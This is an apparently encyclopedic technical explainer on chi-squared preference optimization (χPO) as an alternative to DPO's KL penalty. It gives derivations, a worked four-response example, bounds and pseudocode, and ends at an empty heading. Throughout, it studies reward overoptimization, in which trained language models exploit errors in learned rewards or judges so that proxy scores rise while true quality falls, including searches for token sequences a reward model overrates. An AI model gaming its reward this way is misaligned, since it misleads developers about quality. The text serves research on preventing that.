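# Chi-squared regularization and chi-squared preference optimization (χPO)

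## Background: preference training and the penalty for leaving the reference model

Chi-squared regularization limits how far a language model can move from its starting point when it is trained on human preferences. Preference training needs such a limit because developers cannot directly measure what people want from an answer. They train the model against a learned estimate instead, and optimizing hard enough against that estimate produces poor answers that score well. The usual limit uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Chi-squared divergence is another such measure, and it grows much faster when the model begins to favour responses that the starting model would almost never have produced. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a training method called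 chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which changes one line of the widely used direct preference optimization (DPO).

### From comparisons to a reward

For any prompt x, a language model assigns each possible response y a probability π(y | x). Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. They sample two responses to each prompt from π_ref, and a person marks the better one. Each entry in the resulting dataset is a triple of prompt x, preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻. χPO uses the offline setting, where the dataset is then fixed and nobody labels the responses that the model produces later in training.

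Developers who use a public dataset often don't have the model that generated its responses. For that case, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) suggests first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using the result as π_ref.

To turn comparisons into numbers, nearly all of this work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a reward r(x, y), which nobody observes, and that the reward gap between two responses fixes the odds of preferring one to the other:

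P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two responses have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to pick either one. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that the labeller picks the better response, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. DPO relies on the fact that these probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

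The classical next step is to fit a reward model r̂. Developers commonly take a copy of the fine-tuned model, give it an output layer that produces a single number, and train it to minimize

−log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

averaged over the dataset. This is maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry: the fitted reward is the one that makes the recorded choices most probable.

### The KL-regularized objective and DPO

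With a reward model in hand, developers could simply train the policy to maximize its score. They subtract a penalty instead. Write z for the density ratio, π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), which is the probability that the trained model gives a response divided by the probability that the reference policy gives it. The standard objective, averaged over prompts, is

maximize E_π[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · E_π[ log z ]

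where E_π is an average over responses that the trained model itself generates. The second average is the reverse KL divergence from the reference policy, and β sets its strength. The penalty is there to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model learned to judge, and to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Optimizing this objective takes reinforcement learning, typically an algorithm by the name of proximal policy optimization (PPO): the model generates text, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights, over and over.

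Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip that loop. For one prompt, the objective is a sum over responses:

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The probabilities have to add up to one. At the best such policy, therefore, the derivative with respect to each π(y) equals a common constant λ, so that r(y) − β log z(y) − β = λ for every response. Solving for π gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

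where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible text, which is hopeless, but taking logarithms and rearranging yields an identity that puts it to one side:

r(x, y) = β log z(x, y) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. Putting the identity into the loss for fitting a reward model leaves the DPO loss, again averaged over the dataset:

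−log σ( β log z(x, y⁺) − β log z(x, y⁻) )

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It fits the policy's implicit reward, β log z, to the comparisons, where z is the density ratio between the policy and the reference model. Each gradient step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with the largest pushes on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. The function that converts the density ratio into an implicit reward is called the link function. DPO uses log z, and χPO replaces it with a different function.

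DPO's loss has no explicit KL term, and training evaluates it only on responses in the dataset. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) expands the loss around the starting point, where the trained model still equals π_ref. The expansion gives a term that favours preferred responses and a squared term that limits the log ratios. The gradient of the squared term matches that of the reverse KL penalty if the response pairs come from the current model. In offline training they come from π_ref, so the match is good near the start and worsens as the model moves away. In a toy problem with four possible responses, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large. As β shrank they separated quickly, and at some settings they pointed in opposing directions.

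### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when true quality falls while the score under a learned reward keeps rising. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Huang and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary overfitting. The dataset has no labels for most of the responses a model could write, and a policy that moves toward those responses is optimizing a reward that has not been checked against labels there.

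Measuring the effect requires some access to true quality, but human ratings are expensive at the necessary scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. Larger proxies and more data led to higher peaks in the gold score.

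Most of those reinforcement-learning runs used no KL penalty, so the curves alone do not show that a penalty fails. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL distance but did not measurably raise the gold score at that distance. The penalty's effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping the run early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to hyperparameters, and it comes from one experimental setting.

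DPO can also overoptimize, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which keep the log ratios but change the loss around them, and they tried seven values of β for each. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL distance grew, and the curve from Gao's experiments fitted them well. When β was low enough to let the model move far, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model degraded almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference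 pairs had almost no correlation with the win rate, so training statistics are a poor way to detect overoptimization.

The same pattern appears in a newer model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to satisfy written medical criteria as scored by a weaker judge model, and had a stronger model grade the same answers every 20 steps. On a benchmark of difficult health questions, the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The reward came from a judge applying a checklist, whereas the earlier experiments used a reward fitted to comparisons. The "true" score was also a model's opinion, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose.

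More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They mostly picked the best-scoring of many sampled responses instead of training a policy. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is unsettled, but the square root of the number of comparisons fitted far worse (0.803). If gains come this slowly, a developer with a fixed dataset has good reason to care about the penalty.

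### KL and chi-squared as measures of distance

Reverse KL and chi-squared divergence belong to one family, the f-divergences. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average it over responses from the reference policy:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[ f(z) ]

If the two policies agree everywhere, z is always 1 and the divergence is zero. Taking f(z) = z log z gives reverse KL, because weighting log z by z turns an average over the reference policy's responses into an average over the trained model's. Taking f(z) = ½(z − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence:

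χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E_ref[ (z − 1)² ] = ½ ( E_π[z] − 1 )

Expanding the square gives the second form, because z averages to 1 under the reference policy. In this form, chi-squared is the average of z over the trained model's responses, up to a constant shift and factor, whereas KL is the average of log z over the same responses. The average E_π[z] also measures how well the data cover a policy.

The factor of one half is a convention that not all sources follow. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which extended DPO to a range of f-divergences, lists chi-squared as (z − 1)², without the half. Huang and colleagues include the half in their definition, but when they write the pure chi-squared objective they reuse the same symbol for E_π[z], which is twice the halved divergence plus one. A penalty strength of β in either unhalved form is equivalent to 2β in the halved form.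 All values from here on use the halved form. One advantage of the half is that the chi-squared and KL divergences then agree to second order when z is close to 1, so a given β means about the same under both for small departures from π_ref.

The KL and chi-squared divergences differ greatly when the trained model moves far from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of 0.000001 and training raises it to 0.01, so the density ratio is 10,000. The response adds 0.01 × log(10,000), or about 0.09, to the KL divergence, using natural logarithms. It adds ½ × 0.000001 × 9,999², or about 50, to the chi-squared divergence. Raising the probability another tenfold, to 0.1, would multiply the KL contribution by 12.5 and the chi-squared contribution by 100. Per unit of probability the trained model gives the response, the KL contribution grows with the logarithm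 of the density ratio, while the chi-squared contribution grows with the ratio itself.

If β is 0.1 and the learned reward for this response is one point higher than for all the others, moving a hundredth of the probability onto it raises the average learned reward by 0.01. The response's contribution to the KL penalty is about 0.009, so the move improves the regularized objective. Its contribution to the chi-squared penalty is 5, five hundred times the gain in reward. A response that π_ref produces once in a million samples has very probably never appeared among the labelled pairs for its prompt, and in that case the extra point of reward is the reward model's extrapolation.

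Chi-squared regularization penalizes the policy for leaving π_ref. Distributionally robust training also uses divergences, including chi-squared, but to bound how far the data might shift. For example, *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses KL and Wasserstein versions of robust DPO to guard against changes in people's preferences.

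## Deciding whether a KL penalty is too weak

Chi-squared divergence penalizes large departures from the reference policy more than KL does, but developers can strengthen any penalty by raising β. The argument for chi-squared therefore has to depend on the shape of the penalty. A good penalty is largest where the learned reward is least reliable, and a short proof shows that chi-squared divergence has this property.

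### How reward error grows as the policy moves

The labelled pairs come from π_ref, so a fitted reward r̂ should be accurate, on average, over responses from π_ref. Comparisons reveal only the gaps between rewards, so the error that matters is the error in a gap:

e(y, y′) = [ r̂(y) − r̂(y′) ] − [ r(y) − r(y′) ]

Let ε be the root-mean-square size of e when both responses come from π_ref. (The formulas leave out the prompt. With many prompts, every average runs over them too.) Now suppose the first response comes from another policy π. Reweighting by the density ratio z and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives:

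E_{π,ref} |e| = E_{ref,ref}[ z · |e| ] ≤ √( E_ref[z²] ) · √( E_{ref,ref}[e²] ) = ε · √C(π)

The coverage coefficient C(π) is the average density ratio over the policy's own responses. It equals both E_ref[z²] and 1 + 2χ²(π ‖ π_ref). It is 1 for the reference policy and 1/p for a policy that always gives the same response, where p is that response's probability under π_ref.

For example, suppose a reward model is right except on 1% of π_ref's responses, which it overrates by one point. Then ε is about 0.14. A policy that produces only those responses has C = 100, so the inequality allows an average error of 1.4, and the actual error is 0.99. If the overrated responses make up one in 10,000 instead, ε falls tenfold, √C for a policy that produces only those responses rises tenfold, and the actual error is about the same. The policy's KL divergence doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2, while its chi-squared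 divergence rises about a hundredfold. For a given ε, the possible error grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the chi-squared divergence, whereas a bound in terms of KL would have to grow exponentially with KL.

### Pessimism and concentrability

Suppose developers choose the policy π̂ with the highest fitted reward and compare it with some comparator policy π*. The inequality applies to both, so π̂ can fall short of π* by at most ε√C(π*) + ε√C(π̂). The second term can be large because optimization may well pick a policy that the data hardly cover. Without further information, the guarantee has to allow for the worst-covered policy in the class. Theorists call this all-policy concentrability.

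Pessimism removes the second term by marking down each policy in proportion to its uncertainty. Let developers maximize

L(π) = E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂] − ε√C(π)

By the inequality, L(π) never exceeds the policy's true gain over π_ref. Therefore

true gain of π̂ ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) ≥ true gain of π* − 2ε√C(π*)

The sample size this guarantee requires no longer depends on how well the data cover the trained policy π̂, only on how well they cover the comparator policy. This property is called single-policy concentrability. The guarantee holds for every comparator at once, including π_ref, whose coverage coefficient is 1, so the trained policy can't end up much worse than where it started.

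The chi-squared penalty is a convenient form of this markdown. For any β above zero, ε√C is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β), and βC/2 equals βχ² plus the constant β/2. The fitted gain minus βχ² is therefore a lower bound on the true gain, up to a constant that is the same for every policy. The constant is smallest when β = ε, which suggests using a smaller β as the reward estimate improves. By contrast, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work on linear policies in which the performance of PPO and DPO, which both used KL penalties, depended on all-policy concentrability.

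### Origins in offline reinforcement learning

The reasoning comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the goal is to learn good decisions from a fixed log of past ones. The simplest setting is the contextual bandit, in which a system sees a context, takes an action and records the reward for that action alone. One example is a website choosing which advertisement to show. In this framework, a language model's prompt is the context and its whole response is a single action.

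The standard way to estimate a new policy's value is to weight each logged reward by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the logging policy's. The estimate is right on average but varies widely, because one lucky reward for an action the logging policy almost never took can dominate it. In 2015 Swaminathan and Joachims brought pessimism to this setting by subtracting a term based on the estimate's variance. Later theoretical work showed when pessimism gives single-policy guarantees. Jin and co-authors (2021) studied rewards that are linear in a few known features, and Rashidinejad and co-authors (2021) studied problems small enough to list every context. Zhan and co-authors (2022) used chi-squared regularization in a method that learns density weights. Huang and colleagues note that the methods for general model classes would need substantial changes to run efficiently on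 a language model.

Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023) also addressed computation in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*. Ordinary training methods handle a variance penalty badly because it doesn't break up into a sum over data points. They replaced it with the sum over all actions of π(a | x)/μ(a | x), averaged over the logged contexts, where μ is the logging policy. This penalty does break up into such a sum, so one call to a standard supervised learner solves the whole problem. They acknowledged that their guarantee was somewhat weaker than the one for the variance penalty. It also required μ to give every action a reasonable probability in every context.

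Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, removed that requirement by adding a small constant to the denominator of each weight. This biases every estimate downwards, most strongly for poorly covered actions, so it supplies the pessimism without a separate penalty. Their proof relies on the weighted rewards never being negative, so extreme errors can only be overestimates. They also warned that a large enough penalty outweighs the data, and the learner may then prefer a policy that has never earned any recorded reward to one with good but uncertain results.

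Huang and colleagues started from Wang and colleagues' penalty, E_π[1/π_ref], with π_ref as the logging policy, and changed it to E_π[π/π_ref]. When the policy is identical to π_ref, the earlier penalty equals the number of possible actions. That is tolerable for 20 advertisements, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the penalty would be enormous for every useful policy. The new penalty equals 1 when the policy is identical to π_ref, however many responses exist.

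### A worked example with four responses

Huang and colleagues give an example small enough to calculate by hand. It has one prompt, four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives two of the responses with probability 1/(2n) each, so the dataset may well miss both. For n = 10, the numbers are:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
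| Rare and good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that one of the two rare responses has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but not which. Ten comparisons contain 20 responses, and the chance that none of them is rare is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In that case both candidate rewards fit the data equally well, and in this example the learner picks the wrong one. DPO then returns the KL-regularized policy for the wrong reward, and χPO returns the policy for the same reward under the mixed chi-squared penalty (chi-squared plus KL).

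At β = 0.1, the KL policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales. The safe response gets a weight of 0.5 × e⁵, or 74, and the bad one gets 0.05 × e¹⁰, or 1,101. The other two have a combined weight of 0.45, so the bad response gets 94% of the probability. Under the mixed penalty, z + log z replaces log z in the condition for the optimum, and solving it numerically gives the bad response a density ratio z of 5.2 instead of 18.7. The table also shows each method's result at the β that maximizes its true reward.

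| Policy | β | Probability of safe response | Probability of bad response | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| KL, best β | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, best β | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The two methods differ by 0.33 at β = 0.1, but by only 0.04 when each uses its best β. Nearly nine tenths of the gap came from using the same β for penalties of different strength. Any comparison of DPO with χPO at a single shared β, in a toy problem or on a real model, could be confounded in the same way.

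The KL row at β = 0.1 also shows a known oddity of DPO, which often lowers the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones. The safe and poor responses, the only two that could appear in the data, both lose probability to a response that nobody labelled. The mixed penalty raises the probability of the safe response from 0.50 to 0.72.

The example assumes that the learner guessed wrong. If it had guessed right, the KL policy at β = 0.1 would get a reward of 0.97 and the mixed policy 0.62. Averaged over a right and a wrong guess, the two get 0.50 and 0.49. With only two candidates and no evidence between them, betting on a rare response is a fair bet, and pessimism reduces the loss from a wrong guess without raising the average reward. With thousands of rare responses, the bet is no longer fair, because the response with the highest fitted reward is more likely to be an overestimate.

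### Why the proof needs a second prompt

For a single prompt, a well-chosen β prevents the KL policy from failing even as n grows. Setting β = 1/log n leaves the policy about 1/√n short of the safe response's reward, a rate as good as χPO's. At this β, the bad response is too rare for its inflated reward to matter much, while the poor response still loses most of its probability.

Huang and colleagues' Proposition A.1 adds a second, equally common prompt where a large β does harm, so that every β causes a loss on at least one prompt. The four responses and their reference probabilities are unchanged, but the safe response has a reward of only ζ = log 2/(2 log n) and the others have zero reward. Both candidate rewards agree on this prompt, so there is nothing to learn about it. The KL policy gives the safe response a probability of e^(ζ/β)/(1 + e^(ζ/β)). If β is at least 1/(2 log n), then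 ζ/β is at most log 2 and this probability is at most two thirds. The policy then loses at least ζ/3 on the second prompt, or ζ/6 averaged over the two, which is about 0.06/log n. If β is smaller than 1/(2 log n), the bad response dominates on the first prompt and the average loss is at least 1/16.

χPO can use a β of order 1/√n. That is small enough to pick out the slightly better response on the second prompt. On the first prompt, the bad response's density ratio grows only in proportion to 1/β, so its probability is of order 1/√n. The total error is of that order too. For n = 10,000 and the best β for each, the KL policy falls short by about 0.013 and the mixed policy by about 0.0013. Tuning β cannot remove this tenfold difference, although both losses are small on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

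The proposition holds under narrow conditions. The learner considers exactly two reward functions, and an adversary breaks the tie between them. Breaking the tie with a coin toss would halve the chance of failure but not remove it. The dataset must also miss both rare responses, which happens with probability at least 0.06 (the value for n = 2) and about 0.14 for large n. In the construction, these responses become rarer as the dataset grows, whereas on a fixed problem a growing dataset would eventually include them. The result proves that a KL penalty can be too weak at every β, but it doesn't show how often that happens when the learner is a neural network that can represent a vast range of rewards.

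Comparing β with a threshold gives a rough check on a particular KL-regularized run. A rare response becomes more probable than a common one when β is below the gap in their fitted rewards divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. For a response that is 100,000 times rarer and scores one point higher, the threshold is 1/11.5, or about 0.087. The mixed penalty at the same β would multiply the rare response's probability by only about 10 to 12. A KL penalty is therefore most likely to be too weak when β is small, the fitted rewards vary widely and the reference policy can produce very unusual text.

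### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A popular alternative keeps DPO's logarithm and adds a supervised fine-tuning term, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the data by rewarding it for giving high probability to responses from π_ref. In the example, this term has no effect. One of the two candidate policies favours the first rare response exactly as much as the other favours the second, and π_ref gives the two responses equal probability, so the supervised term is the same for both candidates. They remain tied whatever the term's weight, and the learner can still return the wrong policy.

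The method does have a single-policy guarantee under the further assumption that the set of rewards is convex, meaning that the average of any two allowed rewards is also allowed. The derivation starts from a pessimistic game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the reward that is worst for that policy, with a penalty for rewards that fit the data badly. This game is hard to solve for a language model, but if the opponent moves first, the problem reduces to DPO plus a supervised term. When the set of rewards is convex, the order of moves doesn't matter, by a classical minimax theorem.

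The two rewards in the example do not form a convex set. If the learner could also use their average, it would value each rare response at 0.5, the same as the safe one. The supervised term would then break the tie in favour of this average. With a small β, one prompt and n = 10, the policy would give the safe response a probability of about 0.83 and each rare response about 0.08, for a true reward of almost exactly 0.5. Linear reward models satisfy the convexity assumption. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because there may be no single network of that size that produces the average of two networks' outputs. Huang and colleagues conclude that the supervised term alone does not prevent overoptimization. They prove only that its guarantee can fail without convexity, which leaves open how much the term helps in practice.

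### When reward errors have heavy tails

All of these failures involve a reward between 0 and 1, but a different argument concerns rewards with no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, for responses drawn from π_ref, the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π_ref. If the true utility is not heavy-tailed, such policies are no more useful than the reference policy.

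The construction takes a high threshold t and raises the probability that a response scores above it to c/t, for some constant c. These responses each score at least t, so they add at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q), where q is the original probability of scoring above t. If the scores have a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

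The same construction produces a large chi-squared divergence. Kwa and colleagues illustrate their result with errors that follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. For these errors and c = 1, a threshold of 100 adds about 1.5 to the average error, with a KL divergence of 0.08 and a chi-squared divergence of 45. A threshold of 10,000 also adds about 1.5, but the KL divergence falls to 0.002 and the chi-squared divergence rises to about 4,500.

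A general bound follows from Cauchy-Schwarz. Write X for the error and m for its average under π_ref. Since z − 1 averages to zero under π_ref,

E_π[X] − m = E_ref[ (z − 1)(X − m) ] ≤ √( 2χ²(π ‖ π_ref) · Var_ref(X) )

If the error has finite variance under π_ref and the chi-squared divergence is bounded, the expected error is bounded too. The Student t-distribution above has a variance of 3, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of at most 0.5 can gain at most √3, or about 1.7, from error. A penalty works as well as a cap. The best policy must gain at least βχ² in learned reward to be worth its penalty, and the same inequality limits that gain, so the policy's divergence can't exceed 2Var_ref(r̂)/β². These bounds hold even if the error depends on true utility, but they fail if the variance is infinite. For example, if the chance of the error exceeding t falls only as t^(−1.5), the same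 construction drives the chi-squared divergence to zero as well.

Present reward models may not need this protection. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, built on models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search could not cover every possible sequence, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

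Kwa and colleagues also prove that, when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, relaxing the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit. But true utility declined in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that errors and utility are not independent, because the features that inflate a score also make the response worse. If they are right, heavy tails are a risk for future reward models, and the overoptimization that developers already see depends more on which responses the reward model gets wrong.

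## Deriving and writing the χPO loss

A developer could apply the mixed chi-squared penalty by fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. χPO skips both steps, as DPO does. This requires a formula that converts a response's density ratio z into a reward, up to a constant that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Under the KL penalty, the formula is β log z plus that constant. Other penalties give different formulas, and pure chi-squared divergence gives no usable one.

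### Turning density ratios into rewards

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang and colleagues repeated the DPO derivation for a general f-divergence. For one prompt, the policy maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

under two constraints: the probabilities must sum to one, and none may be negative. The derivative of the penalty with respect to π(y) is βf′(z), because the π_ref(y) in front of f cancels the one inside it. At the optimum, every response therefore satisfies

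r(y) = β f′(z(y)) + λ − ν(y)

The multiplier λ enforces the first constraint and is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels as it does in DPO. The multiplier ν(y) enforces the second. It is never negative, and it is zero for any response with a positive probability. But ν(y) can vary from one response to the next, and nobody can compute it from the policy. The method works only if the optimal policy gives every response some probability, because then ν(y) is always zero and

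r(y) = β f′(z(y)) + λ

The link function is therefore f′. Wang and colleagues require f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero for this result. Under KL, f′(z) = log z + 1, which falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero. If a response had zero probability, giving it a tiny amount would reduce the penalty at an unlimited rate, so no gap in reward could justify leaving it at zero. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence also meet the condition, but total variation and chi-squared divergence do not.

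In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) showed that if f′ has a limit at zero, finite or infinite, the substitution works for every reward and reference policy exactly when that limit is minus infinity. The function f doesn't have to be convex. They built a loss called SquaredPO from the nonconvex f(z) = ½(log z)², whose link function is (log z)/z. A convex f gives a link that never decreases, but this one rises only until z reaches about 2.7 and then falls, so raising a chosen response's probability ratio beyond that point lowers its implicit reward.

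### Why χPO keeps the KL term

For chi-squared divergence, f′(z) = z − 1, which equals −1 at zero. Removing the last of a response's probability therefore has a limited cost, and a large enough gap in reward makes it worthwhile. The optimal density ratio is

z(y) = max( 0, 1 + (r(y) − λ) / β )

Suppose π_ref gives two responses with probability 1/2 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.25. If probabilities could be negative, the optimal ratios would be 3 and −1. Since they can't, the optimum is 2 and 0. Calculating the reward gap from this policy as β times the difference in links gives 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, half the true gap. All larger gaps lead to the same policy, so no policy can represent a gap above 0.5.

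A loss with z in place of log z would run, but fitting it would no longer be the same as fitting a reward model and solving the chi-squared objective. With β at 0.1 and the chosen response at a ratio of 1, the implicit reward gap would be only 0.1 even if the rejected response had zero probability.

Huang and colleagues solve the problem by adding the KL penalty back in. The mixed penalty has

f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z

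and its derivative is (z − 1) + (log z + 1), which gives the χPO link function:

φ(z) = z + log z

Because of the logarithm, φ goes to minus infinity as its input approaches zero, so every response keeps some probability. In the example with two responses, the optimal ratios become about 1.826 and 0.174, and 0.25 × [φ(1.826) − φ(0.174)] gives the true gap of 1.

The chi-squared part of the penalty provides the pessimism, and the KL part makes it possible to train directly on preference pairs. Including KL only slightly weakens the argument for pessimism because KL is never more than twice the chi-squared divergence. The derivation works even with a small weight γ on the KL part, which makes the link z + γ log z.

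### The loss beside DPO's

Substituting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the χPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

−log σ( clip[ β φ(z⁺) − β φ(z⁻) ] )

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the density ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards. True rewards range from 0 to R_max, and the clip keeps the margin between −2R_max and 2R_max. Within that range, the margin is DPO's margin plus β(z⁺ − z⁻).

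The following pseudocode computes either loss for one pair:

```
u_pos = sum_logprob(model, x, y_pos) - sum_logprob(ref, x, y_pos)
u_neg = sum_logprob(model, x, y_neg) - sum_logprob(ref, x, y_neg)

# DPO
margin = beta * (u_pos - u_neg)

# χPO: replace the line above with
margin = beta * ((exp(u_pos) + u_pos) - (exp(u_neg) + u_neg))
margin = clip(margin, -2 * R_max, 2 * R_max)

loss = -log(sigmoid(margin))
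```

The "one-line change" is the new formula for the margin, and the clip is a second, smaller change. χPO uses the same data, the same two models and the same number of forward passes as DPO. Training starts from π_ref, so both ratios are initially 1, the margin is zero and both methods have a loss of log 2.

### One ratio for the whole response

The ratio z is for the complete response, whose probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. The code therefore has to sum the log ratios of all the tokens in the response before taking the exponential.

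In χPO, it matters a great deal whether the code applies φ(z) = z + log z to the whole response's probability ratio or to each token's ratio before adding. The order hardly matters in DPO, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose the trained model makes each of a response's 100 tokens 5% more probable than the reference model does. The response's ratio is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, and φ rises from 1 to about 136. If the code instead applied φ to each token's ratio and added the results, the total would rise from 100 to only about 110. That increase is about twice the change in the response's log ratio, because a ratio r close to 1 is approximately 1 + log r. The token-by-token version would behave much like DPO with β doubled and would lose most of the chi-squared penalty.

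Summing the per-token ratios would also favour long responses. An unchanged token contributes 1 to the sum, so a chosen response with 50 more tokens than the rejected one would have a margin of 5 at β = 0.1 before any training. Averaging the log ratios over the tokens before taking the exponential avoids this bias, but it too changes the penalty. In the earlier example, the ratio would be 1.05 instead of 131.

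### The optimal policy and its bounds

To find the policy that χPO would reach with unlimited data, one has to invert the link function. If z + log z = v, then taking exponentials of both sides gives z·eᶻ = eᵛ. The Lambert W function, which most numerical libraries include, solves equations of this kind: W(s) is the number w for which w·eʷ = s. The optimal policy is therefore

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · W( exp( (r(x, y) − λ(x)) / β ) )

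The constant λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It has no simple formula, but training doesn't use its value. When there are few enough responses to list, a numerical search finds λ(x) quickly because the total probability falls steadily as λ(x) rises.

Huang and colleagues show that, with v = (r − λ)/β, the ratio lies between v/2 and v when v is at least 1, and between e^(v − e) and e^v when v is at most 1. The ratio therefore grows roughly in proportion to the reward for favoured responses and, as under KL, shrinks exponentially for disfavoured ones. Once a response is well above its reference probability, an extra δ of reward adds nearly δ/β to its ratio, whereas under KL it would multiply the ratio by exp(δ/β).

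A short argument turns this into a limit on how far any response can move. The density ratios average to 1 under π_ref, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, and its φ(z) is at most 1. No other response can have a reward more than R_max higher, so φ(z) is at most 1 + R_max/β for every response. When z is above 1, log z is positive and z is smaller than φ(z). It follows that z can't exceed 1 + R_max/β. Starting instead from a response with a ratio of at least 1 gives the lower bound:

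exp( −R_max / β ) ≤ z ≤ 1 + R_max / β

Under KL, the lower bound is the same, but the upper bound is exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the upper bound is 11 under the mixed penalty and about 22,000 under KL. A response that π_ref produces once in a million samples can reach a probability of at most 0.0011% under the mixed penalty, compared with 2.2% under KL.

These bounds apply to the exact optimum for a reward between 0 and R_max. They may not hold for a neural network trained on a finite set of pairs, because the loss has no term for responses outside the dataset.

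### How far each response has to move

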